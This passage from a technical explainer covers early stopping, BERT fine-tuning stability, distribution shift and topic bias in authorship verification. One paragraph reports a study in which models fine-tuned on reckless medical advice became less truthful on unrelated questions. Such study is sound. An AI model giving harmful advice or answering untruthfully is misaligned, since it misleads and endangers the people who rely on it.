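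A developer can also use unlabelled texts to decide when to stop training, by stopping once successive checkpoints assign almost the same labels to them. Some active-learning projects use a similar test to decide when to stop labelling. The test shows that the classifier's labels have settled, but not that they are correct, since a failed run that puts every text in the same category would also pass.

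### What went wrong when researchers fine-tuned BERT

Early advice for fine-tuning BERT was to train for three epochs, regardless of dataset size. The larger version of BERT often failed on small datasets when trained this way, and researchers spent much of 2020 finding out why.

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, used "early stopping" differently, to mean abandoning unpromising random seeds. They fine-tuned the larger BERT 2,100 times on four datasets, changing only the starting weights of the new layer and the order of the training examples. On the three smaller datasets, some runs ended up performing little better than always choosing the most common label, and this was often visible early in training.

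Their method starts t runs, pauses them after a fraction f of training and finishes only the p best. Measured in full training runs, the cost is

t × f + p × (1 − f)

For the paraphrase dataset MRPC, the best plan with enough compute for 20 full runs was to start 41 runs, stop 30 of them after 30% of training, and finish the other 11. Across datasets, stopping runs early gave a small but fairly consistent improvement over 20 full runs.

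Dodge and colleagues also recommended evaluating each run often, because ten evaluations per epoch gave a higher best validation score than one at the end. They selected and reported scores on the same validation sets, which had only 277 to 1,043 examples, so part of that gain must be winner's bias.

Picking the best seeds avoids the failed runs but doesn't explain them. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, tested the common belief that small datasets caused the failures. They cut three datasets to 1,000 training examples and fine-tuned the larger BERT with 25 seeds on each. With three epochs, or about 190 steps, many more runs failed than on the full data. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as three epochs on the full dataset, no run failed on two of the datasets and only one failed on the third. The failures therefore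 came mostly from training for too few steps, although having fewer examples still lowered average performance compared with the full data.

The failed runs' training loss stayed near the level of random guessing, so they had not overfitted. Almost no gradient reached the lower layers of the network. One cause was the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. The standard optimiser, Adam, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Both averages start at zero and are too low at first, so the original version of Adam corrects them. The version that came with BERT left out this correction. With the usual settings, this makes its steps about 6.5 times too large at step 10 and 2.4 times too large at step 190. On a large dataset, most of training takes place after the error has faded, but on a small dataset training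 may end before then.

Mosbach and colleagues recommend restoring the correction, training for 20 epochs and letting the training loss fall almost to zero. The table compares this recipe with the original one over 25 seeds. CoLA scores are correlations multiplied by 100, where 0 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | Training examples | Original recipe, mean (standard deviation) | 20 epochs with correction, mean (standard deviation) |
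|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference), accuracy | 2,491 | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.3 (2.7) |
| MRPC (paraphrase), F1 | 3,669 | 84.0 (3.9) | 90.3 (0.8) |
| CoLA (grammaticality), correlation | 8,551 | 45.6 (25.6) | 62.1 (1.8) |

Accuracy on the RTE development set did not fall even when the training loss was as low as 0.00001, and Mosbach and colleagues conclude that overfitting is not an issue in fine-tuning. That is a strong conclusion to draw from development accuracy alone, which doesn't show whether the probabilities had become overconfident or how the models would do on texts from another source.

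*Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) independently reached similar conclusions. Without the correction, 48% of their runs on RTE scored below 55% accuracy, close to guessing. They also cut datasets to 1,000 training examples and compared three epochs (96 steps) with longer training of 200 to 3,200 steps. With longer training, average test accuracy over 20 seeds rose from 52.2% to 67.5% on MNLI, from 78.6% to 81.4% on QNLI (matching questions to answers) and from 89.7% to 90.9% on SST-2. On the full MRPC and CoLA datasets, longer training made no clear difference.

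Zhang and colleagues scored every run, short or long, ten times on a validation set and applied early stopping. Their results support giving the model enough steps and then choosing a checkpoint, as *StutterStigma-TR* did six years later. But for the larger datasets they used 1,000 validation examples for 1,000 training examples, and few small projects can set aside that many. They also found that trying too many seeds lowered the expected test score, because choosing among them began to overfit the validation set. They recommend trying five or ten seeds.

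With 200 documents, three epochs in batches of 16 is only 39 steps. A poor result after so few steps may mean that the model has barely started learning, and the training loss can show this without any validation texts. The failures described here mainly affected the larger BERT, and Mosbach and colleagues saw no such instability in the base version.

### When the target texts come from elsewhere

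When future texts come from a different source than the training and validation texts, the best stopping point for the validation texts can be a bad one for the future texts. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, found an extreme case in COGS, a dataset for translating English sentences into logical formulas. Its generalisation test contains new combinations of familiar words and structures, and the original study reported 35% accuracy on it.

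The original study scored its models every 500 steps on ordinary validation sentences, with a patience of five. Nearly every reasonable model reaches about 100% accuracy on such sentences, so the score cannot show further progress. When Csordás and colleagues switched off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else, accuracy on the generalisation test rose to 65%. Changing the learning rate and other settings raised it to 81%. In some of their runs, early stopping would have picked a model with less than half the generalisation accuracy reached by the end of the run.

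Even a validation set of new combinations would not have been enough if the researchers had monitored its loss, because loss and accuracy on the generalisation test both rose during training on COGS and one other dataset. On the other dataset, they traced the rise in loss to the wrong answers, whose loss grew by more than the loss on the right answers fell.

Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, saw the same thing in language models that act in simulated environments. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on easy household and science tasks for up to 50 epochs and tested checkpoints every five epochs. Validation loss usually reached its minimum within the first few epochs, but success on harder, unseen kinds of task often kept rising long after that and in several settings peaked near the end. Some late checkpoints did much worse than their neighbours,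 so the final checkpoint was not always a safe choice. Ferraz and colleagues call these findings preliminary. The hard household test has only 61 tasks, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points.

Csordás and colleagues trained models to produce formulas, and the agents in the other study had to complete a whole sequence of actions, so neither study involved a small text classifier. One direct test on text classifiers supports the same conclusion. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) tracked BERT during training on MNLI, with separate results for the minority of examples where the word-overlap shortcut fails. Average development accuracy stopped improving around epoch 5, while accuracy on the minority examples rose until about epoch 10. Training loss on the minority examples took more than 15 epochs to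 approach zero.

The shortcut is easy to learn and fits most examples, so the few exceptions change the model only later. They barely affect a development score computed on texts from the training source, and the paper concludes that stopping by this score is not enough. Like worst-group training, longer training can help in this way only if the training texts contain exceptions to the shortcut.

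Longer training can also deepen reliance on a shortcut. Add a second style cue to the sailing-and-chess example, also right 80% of the time in both sources and with independent errors. Least-squares training from zero, with enough texts to ignore sampling noise, gives these results:

| Training time t | Weight of the topic word | Weight of each style cue | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
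| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 5.6% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 5.6% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 5.0% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 5.0% | 50% |

Early in training, the two style cues together outweigh the topic word when they agree. From about t = 1.1 they no longer do, and the target error jumps from 20% to 50%. The source error and source loss both fall, so a validation set from the training source gives no reason to stop. With only one style cue, the topic word would determine the prediction at every stage, and no stopping point would help.

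Published tests of this effect in small text classifiers are hard to find, and the nearest cases come from language models. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) reports that training for more steps made models worse on texts longer than those they were trained on. With ordinary weight decay, performance on these longer texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, it peaked later, at 44,000 steps. Dropout also reduced the problem substantially.

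*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes 12 language models fine-tuned to give reckless medical advice. Seven of them also became less truthful on unrelated questions. In four of six such cases, an earlier checkpoint avoided this side effect while keeping at least 90% of the performance on the training task. The researchers had to test for the side effect directly to find those checkpoints. For another kind of harmful behaviour, which was closer to the training content, no checkpoint avoided the harm while keeping that level of performance.

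Training longer to gain another point of validation accuracy may not improve accuracy on the target texts if the validation texts come from the training source. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 20,000 image and text models. For text models trained with Adam, improving the score on the training source added little to the score on different data.

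Since longer training can help or harm, a developer who expects a shift should save checkpoints throughout training and score them on labelled texts from another source. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) does this with BERT, using MNLI's "mismatched" validation set, whose examples do not closely resemble the training data, to decide when to stop. The researchers monitored the loss and noticed that early stopping could give worse test results than earlier work, but they had no better justification for any fixed number of epochs. Monitoring accuracy instead might have avoided some of that drop. In the example with two style cues, 50 labelled target texts would usually be enough to distinguish the checkpoints at t = 1 and t = 2.

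## Authorship: when topic passes for style

Most people write about a few subjects, so in almost any corpus the topic of a text is good evidence of who wrote it. Researchers who study authorship usually want to recognise a writer's habits of language instead, but training a classifier on labelled texts does not make it favour those habits over topic.

Verification makes a classifier even more likely to rely on topic. In the sailing-and-chess example, the topic word identifies the right author 95% of the time and the style cue 80%. A verifier can only check whether a cue indicates the same author for both texts. The topic word does so for 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of pairs by one author, and it indicates different authors for 90.5% of pairs by different authors. The rule "same topic, same author" is therefore right 90.5% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% for the style cue,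 so comparing pairs widens the topic word's lead from 15 points to 22.5. In a source where both authors write about both subjects, the topic rule is right only 50% of the time, while the style rule is still right 68% of the time.

Subject matter can reveal who wrote a text even without a labelled sample. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked current language models to name the writer of a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates. In a check on 34 research papers, a model named a co-author for 12% from the keywords alone, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text, including citations. Rewriting a text with an AI model only partly protected its author, because cues in the content remained.

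A paper's topic is legitimate evidence for someone who just wants to know who wrote it. It is much less useful when none of the candidates has written about that topic before, and it points to the wrong person when one candidate writes about another's usual subject.

### A simple verifier that did too well

PAN is a long-running series of competitions in text forensics, in which researchers test their programs on the same sets of texts. Bevendorff, Stein and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation in the Evaluation of Authorship Verification*, found that a very simple verifier could rival the best entries. They called it BAFF, for "Basic and Fairly Flawed". To compare two texts, it works as follows:

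1. Count every run of three characters in each text.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of the two lists of counts, once with raw counts and once with TF-IDF weights.
3. Compute four other standard measures of how much the two frequency distributions differ.
4. Compare the texts' average sentence lengths.
5. Rescale each of these seven numbers to run from 0 to 1 over the whole dataset, and give them to an ordinary classifier.

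Cosine similarity is

(p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …) / ( √(p₁² + p₂² + …) × √(q₁² + q₂² + …) )

where p and q are the two texts' counts or weights. It is 1 if the texts use all the runs in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common.

BAFF, with a decision tree as its classifier, labelled 76.8% of the 500 test cases from PAN 2015 correctly, one percentage point more than the winning neural network. It would have come second on the competition's combined score. In PAN 2014, it would have come first on the essays and third on the novels. Part of its success in 2015 may be winner's bias, because the decision tree was the best of four classifiers that Bevendorff and colleagues scored on the test cases. The other three scored between 66.0% and 70.0%.

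BAFF had little success on other verification problems. When its features were then removed one at a time, removing the TF-IDF cosine similarity lowered accuracy by 19 points, by far the largest drop, which would leave it at about 58%.

### Where the 19 points came from

BAFF computed the document frequencies for its TF-IDF weights from the dataset it was processing. Bevendorff and colleagues replaced them with frequencies from the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English, and also tested both versions without rescaling:

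| Source of document frequencies | Accuracy with rescaling | Accuracy without rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| The competition's own texts | 76.8% | 62.2% |
| Brown corpus | 59.8% | 59.0% |

Computing document frequencies on the whole sample usually does little harm in ordinary classification. But in verification the label is whether two texts belong together, and frequencies computed over texts from a few sources can help reveal that. The PAN 2015 dataset came from only 15 stage plays. If each play supplied an equal share of the texts, a run of characters found in every extract from one play and nowhere else, perhaps part of a speaker's name, would get a weight of log(15), or 2.7. A run found in every extract from all the plays would get zero. This weighting emphasises what distinguishes each play over what the plays share. Frequencies from an outside corpus do this less well, because an expression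 that is common in plays may be rare in the Brown corpus and so get a high weight in every play.

Rescaling probably mattered because the training and test texts had different document frequencies, which put their similarity scores on different scales. Rescaling both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1 would correct this. With Brown frequencies the scales already match, which would explain why rescaling added less than a point.

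### Six biases and a corrected corpus

Bevendorff and colleagues count corpus-based frequencies and rescaling as the first two of six biases. Three more lie in the data:

- **Inconsistent formatting.** Quotation marks, dashes, ellipses and indentation varied between texts. Many of these differences came from a transcriber or a file converter, but character n-grams can pick them up as if they were an author's habits.
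- **Too few writers.** The 100 training cases and 500 test cases of PAN 2015 all came from the same small pool of 15 plays by six authors. Fifteen plays can form only 105 pairs, so the organisers had to cut them into pieces and use the same writers repeatedly.
- **Accidental overlap.** Texts by the same author often shared characters' names, topic words or whole phrases. Some fan fiction in PAN 2014 also reused passages from the original books.

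The sixth bias is in the testing procedure. A program could read all the test cases before answering any of them, whereas a forensic linguist normally works on one case at a time. Bevendorff and colleagues recommend that a verifier process each case separately and keep no information from earlier ones. The verifier then could not use other test cases to compute document frequencies or rescale its features.

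The shortage of writers also makes the competition's scores less certain than they look. If the 500 test cases were independent, an accuracy of 76.8% would have a standard error of 1.9 points. But the cases come from so few plays that the real uncertainty must be much larger, and a one-point lead means very little.

To build a better test, Bevendorff and colleagues took adventure and science-fiction books of the 19th and 20th centuries from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They made 274 cases, 192 for training and 82 for testing. In half of the cases, the two texts come from different books by the same author, and from different series where possible. Within each combination of genre and period, no author appears in more than one case. Most texts are between 3,500 and 4,000 words long. The researchers removed titles, footnotes and obvious quotations, and made punctuation and spacing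 uniform.

A classifier using only TF-IDF cosine similarity scored 74.2% on the PAN 2015 test cases in ten-fold cross-validation, but 57.0% on the new corpus. BAFF without that feature reached 69.5% on the 82 new test cases, with a 95% Wilson interval from 59% to 78%. The remaining measures therefore seem to capture something that carries over from one book to another, though it may not all be style. The corpus controls for genre and period, but a novelist who wrote two books about polar exploration would still repeat much of the vocabulary.

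### Exchanging the authors' topics

BAFF's designers had to take their verifier apart to find out what it relied on. Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021), in *The Topic Confusion Task*, propose a test for attribution that exposes reliance on topic directly, by reversing the link between author and topic:

1. Divide the candidate authors into two equal groups and choose two topics.
2. Train on texts about topic 1 by the authors in group 1 and texts about topic 2 by the authors in group 2.
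3. Tune the settings on texts by all the authors about other topics.
4. Test on texts about topic 2 by group 1 and texts about topic 1 by group 2.

A classifier that used topic alone would assign every test text to an author in the wrong group. One that had learned style imperfectly would also make mistakes, but there is no particular reason to expect those mistakes to favor authors in the wrong group.

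Altakrori and colleagues used articles from the *Guardian* newspaper on politics, society, the UK and the world. Each test had 12 authors with about ten articles per topic, so the training set contained only about 120 articles. They averaged the results over 100 arrangements of authors and topics. The table also gives accuracy on an ordinary cross-topic test, in which the test topics are new but the authors have not swapped topics with each other.

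| Features | Correct author | Wrong author, same group | Wrong author, other group | Correct, ordinary cross-topic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylometric features | 63.1% | 15.7% | 21.2% | 61.2% |
| Part-of-speech n-grams | 72.0% | 11.5% | 16.6% | 71.0% |
| Stylometric and part-of-speech | 79.6% | 8.4% | 12.1% | 79.2% |
| Character n-grams | 70.1% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 77.3% |
| Word n-grams | 62.5% | 7.9% | 29.6% | 77.7% |
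| BERT, frozen | 33.1% | 19.9% | 47.0% | 37.5% |
| BERT, one model per author | 51.6% | 8.2% | 40.2% | 67.3% |
| Random guessing | 8.3% | 41.7% | 50.0% | 7.7% |

The stylometric features are 371 lexical and syntactic measures, and part-of-speech n-grams are sequences such as adjective–noun–verb. For any text, five of the 11 wrong authors are in the correct group and six are in the other, so 55% of errors would fall in the other group if topic had no influence. The share is 57% for stylometric features and 59% for part-of-speech n-grams, so most of their errors seem to come from capturing each author's style incompletely. For character and word n-grams, the shares are 77% and 79%, which suggests that topic often caused their errors.

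Ordinary cross-topic accuracy does not show this difference. Word n-grams beat stylometric features by more than 16 points on that test, but do slightly worse than them once the authors exchange topics. A developer who relied on the ordinary test would choose the wrong features if the authors might take up one another's subjects. Combining word n-grams with stylometric features and part-of-speech n-grams gave the best result on the ordinary test, 83.3%, and still scored 80.3% after the exchange, so word n-grams can contribute when other features limit their influence.

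BERT did badly in both forms. The frozen version, a linear probe, was weak even on the ordinary test. For the other version, Altakrori and colleagues trained a language model for each author and chose the author whose model gave the text the highest probability. That worked much better on new topics, but 83% of its errors after the exchange fell in the other group. They suggest that pretrained embeddings may blur small differences that reveal an author, since "color" and "colour" mean the same thing and should get similar embeddings. The experiment doesn't show how a fully fine-tuned BERT or a newer model would perform.

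The accuracies do not estimate performance in real use, because writers rarely swap subjects so neatly. The test may even be too easy where topics overlap. An article about a British election could appear under either politics or the UK, so swapping those two topics changes much less than swapping sailing and chess.

### Topics with different names

The same difficulty affects any test that holds out whole topics. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong, 2024) uses the term topic leakage for overlap between training and test topics that have different names. The researchers studied the fan fiction that PAN used in 2020 and 2021, which covered about 4,000 "fandoms", each based on a different book, film, game or series. The organisers treated each fandom as a separate topic, even closely related ones such as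 *Star Wars* and *Star Wars: The Clone Wars*.

A small drop in score on unseen fandoms is therefore hard to interpret. Brad, Manolache and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Authorship Verification Experimental Setups*, fine-tuned BERT on this dataset. The model scored 95.6 out of 100 when the test authors and fandoms had both appeared in training, and 91.6 when the fandoms were new. The drop may be small because the model depended little on topic, or because the new fandoms resembled the old ones.

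Sawatphol and colleagues reduce the overlap by choosing a set of topics that are as different from one another as possible:

1. Compute an embedding for every text, and average the embeddings of each topic's texts to get one vector per topic.
2. Start the set with the topic that has the lowest average cosine similarity to all the others.
3. For every remaining topic, compute a leakage score:

   leakage score = (average similarity to the chosen topics) × (highest similarity to any chosen topic)

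4. Add the topic with the lowest score, and repeat step 3 until the set has the desired number of topics.
5. Discard all other topics, then split the chosen ones into training and test topics.

The second factor penalises near-duplicates. Suppose one candidate nearly duplicates a topic already chosen, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the two chosen topics, while another has 0.6 and 0.6. Both average 0.6, but their scores are 0.54 and 0.36, so the method takes the lower-scoring second candidate.

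With 70 topics, the most similar pair of topics split between training and test had a similarity of 0.872. Randomly chosen sets of the same size split *X-Men: Evolution* and *X-Men: The Movie*, which had a similarity of 0.971. Sawatphol and colleagues compared five verifiers on both kinds of set, scoring each by the average of four accuracy measures. PPM uses text compression, O2D2 is the neural network that won PAN 2021, and LUAR is the pretrained authorship model that Nini and colleagues also tested. The topic-word verifier, which is deliberately bad, hides the most frequent words and compares the rest.

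| Verifier | Random topics | Dissimilar topics |
|---|---|---|
| Character n-grams | 0.927 | 0.926 |
| PPM | 0.926 | 0.913 |
| LUAR | 0.889 | 0.887 |
| Topic words only | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| O2D2 | 0.671 | 0.648 |

Only the declines for PPM and the topic-word verifier were statistically significant. Both were small, and the topic-word verifier still scored 0.852 on topics chosen to be unlike each other. Fandom may be a poor measure of topic, since someone who writes romances will probably write them about characters from any series. Content words may also reflect some style, because writers have favourite adjectives and verbs as well as favourite subjects.

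The choice of topics affected which verifier ranked highest. On average, PPM ranked above character n-grams in two of the five random sets, below them in two, and level with them in one. On the dissimilar topics, character n-grams usually ranked first. Sawatphol and colleagues measured how consistent the rankings were across ten test splits using rank correlation, which is 1 if every split gives the same order. The correlation averaged 0.92 for dissimilar topics and 0.86 for random ones.

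With five verifiers, swapping two adjacent verifiers in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so the gain is equivalent to about half a swap between any two splits. The gain also depends on the number of topics chosen. The correlation for dissimilar topics was 0.93 with 80 or 90 topics but only 0.84 with 100, when the set had become almost as repetitive as a random one. A more consistent ranking is useful, but it could still be wrong for a particular target.

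The method also needs plenty of topics to discard. The 70-topic sets still had about 42,000 training pairs. A developer with 200 documents on eight topics cannot discard most of those topics, but can measure how similar they are and put the closest ones on the same side of the split.

### New communities on Reddit

In *Consistent yet Contextual*, Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a test on Reddit, using each discussion community as a stand-in for a topic. They represented each comment by an embedding from a model trained to recognise authors across genres. They then described each author by up to seven clusters of these embeddings, on the theory that most people have several styles.

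The test covered 2,669 authors, each with at least five comments in each of ten or more communities. For every author, the researchers used 60% of the communities for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. As a control, they split the same authors' comments at random, with the same number in each part. The system succeeded if the true author was among its eight most likely candidates.

| Split | True author among the top eight | Average probability given to the true author |
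|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.1% | 0.573 |
| New communities | 68.4% | 0.493 |

Guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time, so the system recognises something that people carry from one community to another. Failures rose by about a quarter, from 24.9% to 31.6%. Yadav and colleagues call the drop in success modest and conclude that their system does not rely solely on community-specific topics, though they acknowledge that topic may still have some influence.

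The drop does not measure how much the system relies on topic. Someone who posts in a community for chess beginners may also post in one for chess problems, and the researchers did not measure how similar the communities were. People also mention their job, their city or their children wherever they write. These details help to identify them in new communities as well as familiar ones, so they would not increase the drop. But some of the drop may have nothing to do with topic, because people adapt their style to their audience.

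The choice of authors probably made the test easier too. Everyone in it wrote in at least ten communities, so each author's training comments came from about six communities or more. The system could therefore learn which habits stay the same when an author changes subject. In a corpus where each author writes about one subject, it would have no examples to learn this from. In a separate analysis of 10,000 Reddit authors, the system gave the correct author an average probability of nearly 0.85 when that person wrote in only a few communities, and much less when they wrote in many. Yadav and colleagues suggest that versatile authors vary their style more, but also that authorship models often learn to associate people with topics. Either would produce this pattern.

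### Masking topic words

A developer who cannot find texts by the same authors on new subjects can try to remove the topic from the texts. The best-known method, text distortion, keeps the k most common words of English and replaces every other word with an asterisk and every number with a hash sign. Halvani and Graner (2020), in *POSNoise*, introduced the kind of masking that LambdaG uses, in which symbols for parts of speech replace topic words. Besides punctuation and function words, it keeps contractions and expressions such as "in contrast". One of their examples comes out as follows, with # for a noun and Ø for a verb:

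| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | Regarding the lexicon, the model allows for clusters. |
| POSNoise | `Regarding the #, the # Ø for #.` |
| Text distortion, k = 170 | `* the *, the * * for *.` |

Halvani and Graner tested six verifiers on seven English corpora. POSNoise gave higher accuracy than text distortion in 34 of the 42 combinations and the same accuracy in four, with gains of up to 10%.

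Halvani and Graner set k, the number of words that text distortion leaves unmasked, to 170 because style words outnumber topic words by the most at that value. Verification improved with higher values of k, but keeping more words also lets through topic words such as "system" and "data". To check whether these words explained the improvement, Halvani and Graner masked three collections of texts with known topics and trained a classifier to predict the topic. Topic prediction also improved as k rose, so at least part of the apparent gain in verification probably came from topic. Any developer whose texts have topic labels can run the same check before trusting a masking method.

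Even heavy masking left some topic information. Using only function words, the topic classifier was right 56% of the time on a news collection with four topics (guessing would give about 25%), 70% on another with five (about 20%), and 35% on questions from ten topics (about 10%). Sports reports may use "he" and "against" more than business reports do. LambdaG relies on similar words, so it faces the same limit. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) cites an older study in which many features thought to be topic-neutral correlated with topic, and treats whether style can be separated from content as an open question.

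The benefit of masking depends on how much the topics change. Altakrori and colleagues applied text distortion, in a version that replaces each character of a masked word, to the *Guardian* articles:

| Features | Exchanged topics, unmasked | Exchanged topics, masked | New topics, unmasked | New topics, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character n-grams | 70.1% | 79.5% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Word n-grams | 62.5% | 76.8% | 77.7% | 77.9% |

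When the topics were exchanged, masking did not change the share of texts assigned to a wrong author in the correct group, which stayed at 6.8% for character n-grams and 7.9% for word n-grams. The entire gain came from assigning fewer texts to authors in the wrong group, which is what masking should achieve. When the topics were new but not exchanged, masking barely improved accuracy for word n-grams. If the authors keep to their old subjects, masking may well lower accuracy.

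Masking also removes style. If someone always writes "colour", "definately", and "purchase" instead of "buy", masking hides all three habits. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) points out that text distortion can even erase function words. "Whilst" is not among the 170 most common English words, so text distortion would replace it with an asterisk and weaken the style cue in the sailing-and-chess example. POSNoise would keep "whilst" because it keeps conjunctions.

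Masking can also disrupt pretrained neural models, so the impersonation study applied POSNoise only to its non-neural verifiers. But leaving the text unmasked is risky too, because a network that produces a single embedding per text typically mixes style with content, according to *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026). As a compromise, *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* (2025) masks content words at random during training, so the model has to rely more on function words but still gets enough content words to learn an author's consistent choices.

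Replacing only names is milder still. Brad and colleagues found that their BERT verifier relied heavily on characters' names, so they replaced each name with its type, such as "person" for "Wolverine". On fan fiction by new authors in new fandoms, the score rose from 81.7 to 83.1. On posts from a Reddit forum about the darknet, which were very different from the training texts, it rose from 67.0 to 72.6. Much of this larger gain seems to come from a better-placed boundary between "same author" and "different authors". AUC, which depends only on how the verifier ranks the pairs, rose by 3.4 points, while the measure closest to plain accuracy rose by 9.0. A few labelled pairs from the forum might have corrected the boundary without any masking.

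## Authorship: genre, time, length and unknown authors

People write differently in a formal report than in a chat message, and differently at 30 than at 20. A verifier can therefore fail on new texts even when topic plays no part. *When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of genre and time in one German corpus, AVShift.

### Three genres by the same writers

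AVShift contains over 150,000 pairs of texts from a fan-fiction website where people write stories, review each other's stories and chat in a forum. The texts date from 2004 to 2025. For the genre tests, Kiefer and colleagues put 80% of the authors in the training set, 10% in the validation set and 10% in the test set, so no author appears in more than one set. In half of the pairs, both texts have the same author. To limit the influence of topic, two stories by one author always come from different works, two reviews discuss different stories, and two forum posts come from different threads.

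Kiefer and colleagues tested seven verifiers and singled out the best of each type:

- **Gemma**, an open language model with 31 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned with low-rank adapters to decide whether two texts have the same author.
- **XGBoost**, a set of decision trees that uses the differences between two texts on more than 4,000 features, such as counts of word pairs, character sequences and punctuation marks.
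- **MSR**, a pretrained model that produces style embeddings. They left it unchanged and used the labelled pairs only to set the similarity above which two texts count as having the same author.

Gemma did best on every test, with a highest F1 of 0.89 on pairs of reviews, 0.80 on stories and 0.78 on forum posts. Training it on stories or forum posts instead of reviews lowered its F1 on reviews by about 0.2. When it was tested on forum posts, though, training on reviews or stories worked better than training on forum posts. Kiefer and colleagues suggest that forum posts are weaker training material, but the forum dataset was also the smallest of the three.

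In a harder test, the two texts in each pair came from different genres. Gemma did best after training on a mixture of all the genres and genre combinations, better even than after training on the exact combination being tested. With mixed training, it reached 0.77 on pairs of one review and one forum post, so varied training texts recovered much of the loss. But the mixture included every genre in the test, so the result does not show how well Gemma would do on a new genre, such as emails.

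Kiefer and colleagues also measured how well each feature survives a change of genre:

stability = 1 − (variation within one author across genres) / (variation between authors)

A positive stability value means the feature varies more between people than within one person's writing. Between reviews and forum posts, 85% of the features had positive stability, but between reviews and stories only 48% did. Which features were most stable also depended on the genres compared. Of the 100 most stable features for one pair of genres, between 5 and 27 were among the 100 most stable for another pair. Many of the least stable features were four-character sequences. These included "elte" and "ckte", common endings of German past-tense verbs, which probably reflect storytelling more than the individual author's style.

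### The same comparison with less data

The three genres differ in text length and number of pairs, so Kiefer and colleagues repeated the comparison with both held equal. They cut long texts and joined short ones by the same author to make every text 500 words long, and they reduced every dataset to 3,640 pairs.

| Test pairs | Best F1, full data | Best F1, matched data | Top method on matched data |
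|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviews | 0.89 | 0.86 | MSR |
| Two stories | 0.80 | 0.74 | MSR |
| Two forum posts | 0.78 | 0.74 | XGBoost |
| Texts from two genres | up to 0.77 | 0.67 to 0.68 | No clear winner |

Gemma lost its clear lead, but the differences between it and the top method were not statistically significant. Mixed training no longer helped. The scores on pairs from two genres are worse than they look, because labelling every pair "same author" in a balanced set gives an F1 of 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1).

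Kiefer and colleagues attribute the drop on these pairs mainly to the smaller training sets. The matched test changed text length and dataset size together, so it cannot fully separate their effects. However, reviews and forum posts average fewer than 200 words, so matching made them longer, and their lower scores cannot be due to shorter texts.

This is a reason to try a feature-based classifier or fixed style embeddings on a small corpus before fine-tuning a large model. MSR needs labelled pairs only to set one threshold. Even the reduced datasets probably included several hundred authors, since no author contributed more than ten pairs to the full datasets. A corpus of 200 documents by ten authors has far less variety, and the results of this test do not justify using such a corpus to compare texts across genres with any of the methods tested.

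### News articles and tweets

CrossNews is an English dataset that pairs journalists' articles with their tweets. In *CROSSNEWS*, Ma, Le and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers on texts by more than 2,200 journalists and tested them on texts by 500 others from three different newspapers. They joined short tweets until each text had at least 500 characters. The table gives accuracy on balanced pairs, so guessing would score 50%.

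| Method | Training pairs | Two articles | Two tweets | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-grams | Articles | 69.5% | 49.5% | 52.4% |
| N-grams | Tweets | 51.1% | 69.4% | 52.5% |
| N-grams | One of each | 58.3% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| LUAR | Articles | 73.7% | 61.1% | 59.8% |
| LUAR | Tweets | 68.6% | 72.9% | 63.7% |
| LUAR | One of each | 75.5% | 69.6% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3, prompted | None | 76.1% | 84.9% | 58.9% |
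| SELMA | None | 85.8% | 66.1% | 78.5% |

The n-gram verifier did no better than guessing when it was trained on articles and tested on tweets, or the reverse. Its F1 is misleading here, because the version trained on articles had an F1 of 0.66 on tweets but an accuracy of 49.5%. Some of the verifier's most important features were specific to one genre, such as the word "said" in articles and the hash sign in tweets.

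Ma and colleagues introduced SELMA, which compares embeddings from a language model instructed to retrieve stylistically similar text. It uses labelled pairs only to set a threshold, and it did best on articles and on mixed pairs. Topic may explain part of its success, since 97.6% of the test journalists write mainly about one topic. When Ma and colleagues used only texts about global politics, the prompted Llama model's accuracy on tweets fell from 84.9% to 65.9%, and SELMA's accuracy at attributing articles to one of 75 journalists fell from 64.4% to 52.2%.

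Attribution across genres was harder still. With 500 candidates and 30 known articles from each, the n-gram method correctly attributed 61.4% of new articles but only 8.1% of tweets. SELMA correctly attributed 56.9% of the articles and 18.4% of the tweets.

Kiefer and colleagues later fine-tuned Gemma on CrossNews and raised the best F1 by 0.11 on tweets and 0.07 on mixed pairs. These gains fit their finding that the large model's advantage depends on plenty of data, since CrossNews has about 80,000 training pairs of each type.

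### Years between texts

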